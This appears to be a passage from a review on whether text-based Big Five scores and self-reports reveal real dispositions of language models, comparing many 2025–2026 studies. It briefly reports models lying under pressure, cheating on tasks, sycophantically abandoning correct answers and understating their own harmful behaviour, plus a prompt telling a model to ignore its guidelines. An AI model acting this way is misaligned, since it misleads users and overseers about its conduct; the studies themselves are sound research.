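The human average for neuroticism is 0.512. The Reddit user's reply to this post scored 0.165 higher, and Llama 3.3's reply scored 0.027 lower than the Reddit user's. Only the difference between the two replies could describe Llama 3.3, and it suggests slightly less neuroticism than a person would show. A single human reply is a poor guide to the effect of a post, and the researchers chose these comments as illustrations, so the figures only show how to separate the effect of the post from that of the model.

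The narrator's effect on the score is harder to isolate. Someone who is upset about constantly losing their keys after a car accident isn't necessarily neurotic, because the distress has an obvious cause. The classifier can't separate that distress from neuroticism, since it converts the whole comment into one list of numbers. Deleting the clause about the accident and rescoring the comment would show how much that clause contributed.

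Averaging over thousands of comments doesn't solve this problem. People answered the same posts, so comparing the model with them removes most of the effect of the posts, but not the effect of the narrators the model invents. Llama 3.3's average neuroticism score is 0.062 below the human average, possibly because the model gives its narrators calmer lives than real Reddit users have.

### From stable scores to no hallucination

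Zhang and colleagues conclude that their text scores are free of such influences. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Hallucination corrupts the content of a model's answers.
2. PsyAttention uses psychological features instead of content.
3. The scores barely change when researchers draw new seed texts.
4. Therefore, hallucination does not affect the scores.

Hallucination corrupts the content of a text, and an invented story also changes its form. An anecdote about an accident, for example, adds past-tense verbs and more uses of "I" and "my". These changes could affect the results of even a tool that ignored content.

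PsyAttention uses content, and even its psychological features depend on it. For example, "Since my accident I keep misplacing my keys and it scares me" and "Since my promotion I keep misplacing my keys and it amuses me" have identical grammar, and first-person singular pronouns make up 4 of the 12 words in each. But the first sentence has one negative emotion word, "scares", which is 8 per cent of its words, and the second has none. Changing the invented event and the reaction to it is enough to change a feature that tools use to score neuroticism.

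The scores did change little over the ten runs, apart from the inconsistencies in the published figures. But the conclusion follows only if hallucination would have made them change more. Suppose PsyAttention flags 30 per cent of a model's texts as neurotic when the model invents nothing, and 90 per cent when it invents an unhappy narrator. If the model invents such a narrator in half its texts, the flagged share is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. With equal numbers of seed texts by students with and without the trait, the scoring rule gives

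score without invented narrators = (1 + 7 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) = 2.38

score with invented narrators = (1 + 7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 3.25

The unhappy narrators raise the model's score above the cut-off of 3, so the model now counts as neurotic. The score is also more stable with these hallucinated narrators than without them. With 120 texts per run, its variance due to chance is about 0.011 with them and about 0.022 without.

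Lin points out that a bias a model has absorbed from its training data can also make its scores steady but wrong. A stock narrator, such as OLMo's diarist who walks by the river, would be a bias of this kind.

### Disagreement as a sign of hallucination

Some researchers do treat instability as the mark of hallucination. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, rephrase a question several times and take the model's most probable answer to each version, so that random sampling plays no part. Their measure, paraphrase consistency, is

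number of answers that match the most common answer / number of paraphrases

If seven of ten answers are the same, the consistency is 0.7. They reserve the word hallucination for disagreement between the answers.

This works well when a model lacks the answer and picks one at random. If it picks evenly and independently among five plausible answers, ten picks will all agree about once in two million attempts. Full agreement is therefore strong evidence that the answers weren't picked at random, but it is no evidence against a learned error. A model that repeats a learned error 95 per cent of the time will give the same wrong answer to all ten versions in about 60 per cent of tests.

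Flouro and Chadwick asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which planet is the largest. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, with a consistency of 0.2. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters, it answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times, with a consistency of 0.6. This result isn't typical, because the compressed model was less consistent than the original over 50 factual questions. But it shows that an answer can become more stable and less accurate at the same time.

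Flouro and Chadwick accept this, and they classify stable errors as bias or missing knowledge. Perfect stability would then rule out hallucination, but only because their definition excludes stable errors. Zhang and colleagues can't defend their conclusion this way, because they define hallucination as inaccurate or irrelevant answers, and a model can give the same inaccurate answer every time.

Rewording a question can still reveal errors that repeating it would miss. OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to Šekrst's plain question. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious 19 times.

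The same method could expose an invented biography. If a model says in separate conversations that it grew up in Ohio, Leeds and Chennai, at most one of these claims can be true. But a trait score doesn't record these details. Ten narrators from different towns may all be lonely, and their neuroticism scores will then be similar. To find inventions by looking for disagreement, researchers have to compare the biographical claims in the texts rather than the scores.

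### Whether models can report their own dispositions

Not every first-person statement by a model is invented. For example, "I tend to give way when someone disagrees with me" could be an accurate description of a chat model. If such self-descriptions were reliable, they would be useful evidence about a model's personality.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, summarise two experiments with encouraging results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than another model with the same information. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors, and the models then reported those weights accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that models can sometimes state a rule they learned during training.

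Singh and colleagues think the evidence for self-monitoring is still too weak. In an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues tested four open models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its internal activity. The models often reported tampering here too. They seem to detect something unusual without being able to identify the cause.

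Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested knowledge of dispositions more directly. They gave nine models, three of them in two versions, nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each test measured how often a model did something under different conditions. The sycophancy test, for instance, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The researchers then asked for predictions of these rates and compared the predictions with the measured rates. The table shows the average correlations.

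| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, acting as analyst | The same measured behaviour | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
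| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

Given the same information, the models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did, although this may be partly because the researchers averaged them, which cancels out some errors. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no more self-knowledge than the smaller models. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that it predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than it did for AI agents in general.

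*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more positive. It interprets the earlier experiments as showing that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but not that they are aware of their own processing. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage, since each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. Training may explain the difference, because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, whereas most of Blandfort and Pawar's results concern models without such training. When Blandfort and Pawar did train models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it.

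These tests did not cover the Big Five. The correlations also measure whether a model can identify the conditions in which it behaves worse, and a model might describe its overall behavior accurately without being able to do that. Still, the results suggest that a sentence such as "I stay calm under pressure" mostly reflects a general idea of AI assistants, with a flattering bias. A tool that scores the sentence for neuroticism will include that bias in the score.

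### The novelist's style

The best defence of text scores is that the style of a text may reveal something about a model even if every stated fact is made up. A novelist can invent every character and event in a book and still be recognisable from the sentences. Šekrst argues that a model's statements about itself are not evidence for what they claim, but accepts that they can be good evidence of other things about the model, such as its training.

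This defence works only if the tool relies on features that stay the same when the narrator changes and that differ between models. If a model writes as an anxious widower and then as a cheerful nurse, and the two texts get quite different neuroticism scores, the tool is scoring the characters rather than the model. A warm, tidy style that all chat models share may separate them from people, but it can't show that one model is more agreeable than another.

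The features must also be related to the trait. Turning verbs into nouns, which Nieth and colleagues found in nearly all their models, could help identify machine text, but it doesn't show that a model is conscientious. Even a link between style and trait that holds in people may not hold in models, which acquire their habits differently.

A more modest defence is that the choice of narrator is itself a habit of the model. A novelist whose heroes are always lonely has a lasting tendency, whatever the novelist's own social life. If Llama 3.3 usually invents calm and kind narrators, a trait score can measure that tendency, and the score may be useful to someone who wants the model to write stories or posts. But it should then be described as a score for the model's narrators under a certain kind of prompt, because it would not show that the model itself is calm.

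### Control experiments

Researchers could estimate how much of a score comes from invented lives by telling the model to write as an AI and comparing its scores with and without that instruction. This removes the human biography but may replace it with another character, since fiction has many cold or lonely machines. The model may also ignore the instruction, as OLMo did in about half of its diary entries. Chen's instruction, which tells the model not to claim a past, changes less. Researchers should compare it with an unrelated rule of similar length, because any added instruction could affect the style. If a model's neuroticism score falls only under the instruction about the past, the invented lives were contributing to it.

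Researchers would also have to check that the invented details are gone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides instructions for a language model to do this, covering anecdotes ("when I was younger"), claims about a home, family or hobbies, and references to daily life ("earlier today I"). People should check a sample of the results, because the judging model will make mistakes too.

Masking content words tests the defence based on style. A program replaces nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, and leaves the grammatical words and punctuation. "I can't recall where I put my keys since my car accident" becomes "I can't VERB where I VERB my NOUN since my NOUN NOUN". The old classifier wasn't trained on such text, so researchers would have to train a new one on masked human essays and measure its accuracy. If it predicts people's traits no better than chance, the remaining features can't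 support a trait score for a model. If it does better, its scores for models no longer depend directly on whether the narrator had an accident or a promotion. A personal story will still contain more uses of "I" and "my" than an impersonal one, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with pronouns masked too.

Human continuations of the same seed texts would show how much of the score comes from the opening sentence. The Essays dataset already contains one continuation of each, but the student who wrote the opening also wrote the continuation. Assigning the seed texts to other people at random would be better, because the writer's personality would then be unrelated to the opening. If their continuations score as high as the model's, the score is no reason to attribute the trait to the model.

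Researchers can also use the same texts for a test with shuffled seeds. They would first correlate the scores of the model's continuations with those of human continuations of the same seed texts. They would then shuffle the pairs many times, matching each model text with a human text from a different seed, and recalculate the correlation each time. With 120 seed texts, shuffled pairs will rarely produce a correlation above about 0.18. If the real pairs correlate at 0.5, and people and the model react to the seed texts in the same way, about half the variation between texts comes from the seeds.

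Finally, researchers can check whether the score changes with the narrator. They can record each narrator's age, work, family, health and recent troubles, then compare the scores of texts with different narrators. They could also assign the narrators, for example by having every model write as the same 20 people. In long conversations, they should check the narrator more than once, because *The Assistant Axis* found that models can drift away from the assistant character in some ordinary conversations.

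| | Score holds | Score changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrator changes** | The score may reflect the model's style or a constant tendency of the tool | The score probably follows the narrator |
| **Narrator stays the same** | The effects of model and narrator can't be separated | The topic, the wording of the prompt or chance affects the score |

The ten runs by Zhang and colleagues belong in the column where the score holds, but nobody can tell which row applies because the researchers did not record the narrators.

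## Whether text scores agree with other evidence about the model

If a text score measures a model's extraversion, it should agree with other evidence of that trait, such as readers' impressions or the model's choices. This agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait is called convergent validity. The scores should also have discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits don't all rise and fall together.

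### A table of traits and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both properties in one table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The example below uses invented figures for a group of models, with each model's extraversion (E) and agreeableness (A) measured both by questionnaire and from free text.

| | Questionnaire E | Questionnaire A | Text E |
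|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire A | 0.30 | | |
| Text E | 0.55 | 0.15 | |
| Text A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In this invented example, scores from the two methods correlate at 0.55 for extraversion and 0.50 for agreeableness. Campbell and Fiske required these correlations to be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, whether the methods differ (0.15 and 0.10) or are the same (0.30 and 0.70). The example fails this second requirement because the text scores for extraversion and agreeableness correlate at 0.70. A classifier that reacted to cheerful wording could cause this by raising both scores.

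*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these requirements to models playing 75 characters. It measured six narrow traits with three methods, one based on open-ended answers. Measures of the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average, and 68 per cent of 360 tests met all the requirements. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, both part of openness, were the hardest to tell apart from other traits. The differences between the characters came from the prompts, so the result shows that methods can agree about a personality described in a prompt. Agreement is harder to achieve for models without an assigned character.

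### Self-report compared with readers' ratings

When a model's questionnaire answers don't match its behaviour, the model may be describing itself badly, or traits used to describe people may not suit it well. To separate these explanations, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The items were 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each.

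Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the statements produced five traits:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and a readiness to refuse
- boldness: original and opinionated answers
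- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The scales were very reliable. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97, and the same five traits appeared in both halves of the runs.

The models also answered 20 everyday requests five times each, producing 2,500 texts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the texts on the five traits, but none rated texts by a model from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 texts. The table shows correlations across the 25 models, and the last column gives the reliability of the human ratings.

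| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and model judges agreed moderately well, at 0.51 on average, but self-report correlated with human ratings at only 0.09. With 25 models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero, so the figures for individual traits are uncertain. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings is more precise, and its 95 per cent interval of −0.07 to 0.18 rules out even a moderate link overall.

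Noise in the human ratings can't explain the result, because the ratings were reliable enough that self-report could have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest case because it is the trait people rated most reliably and the one on which they agreed most with the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

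Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 per cent of the maximum that the measures' reliability allows, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, and at 0.35 with how often it offered further help.

The questionnaire's statements and scenarios covered the same tendencies, but scores from the two formats correlated at −0.07. Contreras acknowledges that models may behave differently in a survey than in a chat. The gap between self-report and behaviour could therefore be partly due to the difference in prompts.

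### Why agreement with model judges is weak evidence

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

Simple algebra shows why these figures look suspicious. Suppose that self-report, human ratings and judges' ratings all reflect one trait and have nothing else in common. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be their correlations with that trait, none of them negative. Then

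self-report and people = *ab*

self-report and judges = *ac*

people and judges = *bc*

Multiplying the last two gives *abc*<sup>2</sup>. Because *c* can't exceed 1, *ab* must be at least 0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31. The observed figure is 0.18, which suggests that self-report and the judges share something that people's ratings lack.

One possible explanation for the link between models' self-descriptions and judges' ratings of their text is a shared idea of what a good assistant is like. The judges and the models under test are all chat models with similar training, so a model that describes itself in line with that idea may also write in a way that judges approve of. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the link, which remained after Contreras controlled for them.

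This evidence is only suggestive, because with 25 models the gap between 0.31 and 0.18 could be chance, and on the other four traits the judges hardly agreed with self-report either. The evidence of bias is clearer for the judges' ratings of verbosity, which correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A text score supported only by a model judge could therefore largely measure length.

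### Self-report compared with choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in psychological tasks. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which the model, told that some cards lose points, chooses how many of 32 to turn over. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user had given the opposite opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

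About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction found in research on people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82 per cent of links in the expected direction.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. This greatly raised their agreeableness scores on the questionnaire but had a small and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A prompt may therefore change how a model describes itself without changing its choices much.

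The tests of individual models relate differences in score between runs of the same model to differences in its behaviour. This is a weakness because the runs varied only in temperature, random seed and a general system prompt, so the model's disposition probably changed little. Contreras compared different models, which is a better test of whether a score can distinguish between them.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used more closely matched measures of self-report and behaviour. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into statements about the advice a model gives. From these they made 2,262 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions. In one scenario, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked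 their savings or work schedule.

The researchers told 25 models to recommend one action, in their own words. Gemini 3 Flash labelled each reply with the action it supported, and its labels matched the researchers' own in all 100 replies they checked. For the comparison with self-report, they used only scenarios on which people were divided, so that a model wouldn't choose an action merely because it was obviously right.

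Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These levels aren't directly comparable, because the rate of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive option. The stronger finding is that models' self-reports often failed to predict how they ranked against one another in the scenarios. Random variation in the advice probably doesn't explain this, since a model usually recommended the same action in more than 90 per cent of its replies to a scenario.

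Models can also describe themselves less favorably than their choices suggest. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, models chose between two sensible courses of action in concrete situations. Their questionnaire scores differed from their choices by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that they are always too favorable.

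### When self-report does predict behaviour

Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions about one specific act, based on the theory of planned behaviour. They asked whether a model intended to turn cards over carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

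The researchers gave 11 models four tasks like those in *The Personality Illusion*. The models answered the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. For each model, the researchers correlated its answers with its behaviour across 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions. The table shows the average correlations, which use attitudes for the honesty task and intentions for the others.

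| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with no correlation above 0.07 in the expected direction.

Some of the agreement within a conversation came from the questions themselves. Each version of the questionnaire described a policy, such as avoiding losses, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. This explains why the link for sycophancy disappeared when the questions were asked in a separate conversation. A model's self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (0.59), but its sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). No description of a general tendency, including a text score, can predict behaviour that changes this much with the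 context.

Stereotyping was very consistent, at 0.98, but when a model reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. Still, anyone who took the self-report at face value would wrongly expect fewer stereotyped answers.

When self-reports and behaviour were collected in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link between the two overall. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the other nine. Self-report was therefore useful only for some models, and only when the questions named the act and the behaviour was stable.

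Tests of sexism, racism and morality have the same problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on these tests with their behaviour, and Kocielnik and colleagues describe the links it found as weak to negative.

### Real differences and response bias

Poor self-report doesn't mean that all models are alike. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that neither a general lean towards one end of the scale nor chance could explain. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as pleasantness, morality and association with a gender. Each model rated each word five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The researchers divided every rating into parts:

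rating = overall average + effect of the word + model's lean + model's own reaction to the word + random variation

The effect of the word is the part of its ratings shared across models. For example, models rate "holiday" as more pleasant than "funeral". If a model rates "holiday" as less pleasant than we would predict from the other models' ratings and its own general tendency to rate words as pleasant or unpleasant, the difference is that model's own response to the word.

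On average, the models' own reactions made up 16.9 per cent of the variance, and agreement about the words made up 32.1 per cent. Lean and random variation made up the remaining half. The share from own reactions ranged from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for gender association. A model's reactions on one quality were easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 than from other models' reactions.

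This is good evidence of lasting differences between models, but only in how they rate single words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences persist in context or predict behaviour. A model that rates "argument" as unusually unpleasant might avoid arguments with users, or the rating might have no effect on how it behaves.

Meyer and colleagues found that the differences between models on Big Five questionnaires came mostly from a tendency to favor certain answers regardless of what the items said. They extended their analysis to 24 measures of risk preference, some of which used choices instead of statements. Choice tasks can be biased in the same way. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will appear to seek risk.

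The share of items on which trait and lean favour opposite answers almost entirely predicted how reliable each of the 29 measures appeared. Researchers could also change a model's profile by selecting different items. Behaviour is therefore a good check on a text score only if the task balances its answer options.

### Whether the Big Five describe models

The Big Five summarize how people differ, and models may differ along other lines. In the answers that Zierahn and colleagues collected from 244 models, four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more. This is a severe failure of discriminant validity, meaning that the questionnaire hardly measured separate traits. It occurred even though the researchers had adapted the items for language models until they covered the intended content well enough, which the original human items did not.

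Even a questionnaire that separates the traits may only test whether models understand its items. An item about having a forgiving nature, for example, obviously measures agreeableness. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models could often identify the trait from the wording. The models' questionnaire answers clustered by trait, but scores based on the probabilities of generated text did not. A model can therefore answer agreeableness items consistently even if it is not consistently agreeable.

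Free text has produced a more encouraging result for values. Lin describes research that scored values in models' free text and largely reproduced psychologist Shalom Schwartz's structure, which places compatible values side by side on a circle. Lin suggests that a failure to find human structures in questionnaire answers may be a fault of the method rather than proof that the attributes are missing. The result supports using free text, but the scoring tool may have supplied some of the structure. If the tool learned from human writing that power and achievement go together, it may score them together whoever wrote the text.

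The answer also depends on what a Big Five score is used for. Readers may well agree that one model's texts seem more agreeable than another's, and a text score could predict that impression. But the questionnaire evidence gives little reason to assume that models have five separate dispositions like those of people.

### Traits derived from what models do

Another approach is to record what models do and look for traits in the records. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of agents doing 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, research and dialogue. The agents ran on 80 models. For each record, the researchers calculated 211 features describing the agent's actions, such as how often it made a plan or checked a result, and 107 LIWC measures of its language.

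After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, they kept features that passed three tests:

1. Two halves of a model's records for a task had to give similar values, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
2. Differences between models had to carry over from one task to another, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
3. Differences between models had to make up at least 10 per cent of the variance.

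Of the 79 features that passed, 48 came from LIWC. These results provide some of the cross-task evidence that the studies of essays and tweets lacked. Made-up narrators should also matter less here, because an agent repairing software has little reason to invent a personal history. But the threshold correlation of 0.3 is low. At that level, a model's position on one task accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation on another.

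Factor analysis reduced the features to six traits, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. These names can mislead, because a "responsible" model is one that uses words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", and an "energetic" one uses phrases like "let me check". "Talkative" refers to writing in full sentences rather than writing a lot.

The six traits were almost unrelated to self-reported Big Five scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. The energetic trait and extraversion correlated at 0.07. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. It could also mean that the paired traits measure different things, since writing "let me check" during a repair is a doubtful sign of extraversion.

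The argument for such traits is that they are based on differences models show at work. More planful models, for example, completed more of their tasks (a correlation of 0.38). A developer choosing a model for long programming jobs would probably learn more from that than from an openness score. The traits could also reveal changes between versions that success rates don't show. Newer models tended to write in a less "responsible" style (a correlation of −0.68 between that trait and release date).

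The language traits depend on which models and tasks the researchers included, and the absolutist factor was the least stable when they left out one task at a time. Without data from people doing the same tasks, nobody can say whether a model is more planful than a person. Contreras showed that traits made for models don't fix the problems with self-report either. Researchers still need to check the language traits against readers' impressions, particularly when the traits' names suggest more than the word counts can support.

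### What would support a text score

When a model's self-report and its text score disagree, either or both could be wrong, so evidence against self-report doesn't validate text scores. Contreras showed that people and model judges can agree about the texts, which supports ratings of the traits they judged. That result doesn't support a Big Five classifier trained on student essays, whose scores would still need to be compared with human ratings of the same machine texts.

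The next table shows what some of the main studies checked. A separate task means one that did not supply the score under test.

| Study | Source of the score | People rated machine texts | Behaviour in a separate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Continued essays | No | No |
| Song and colleagues | Posts and replies | No | No |
| Sotto Porat and Rabinovich | Reddit comments | No | No |
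| Zheng and colleagues | Short answers about the model's writing | Yes, 44 answers | No |
| Contreras | Questionnaire | Yes, 300 texts | Yes, everyday requests |
| Han and colleagues | Questionnaire | No | Yes, psychological tasks |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Questionnaire | No | Yes, psychological tasks |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Questionnaire | No | Yes, advice |

The studies with behavioural evidence tested questionnaires, and those that scored free text did not test whether the scores predicted the model's behaviour elsewhere. Readers' judgements gave some support to Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's classifier, but the readers had judged posts written by people, not by models.

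A direct test would begin with text scores and blind human ratings for many models. Researchers would then measure behaviour with new prompts, for example how patiently each model deals with a rude user and how many unusual ideas it suggests for a party. The agreeableness score should predict patience better than the openness score does, and the openness score should better predict the number of unusual ideas. Both scores should also predict behaviour better than text length alone does.

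Such a test needs more models than most studies have used. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. The number is higher if many of the models are closely related.
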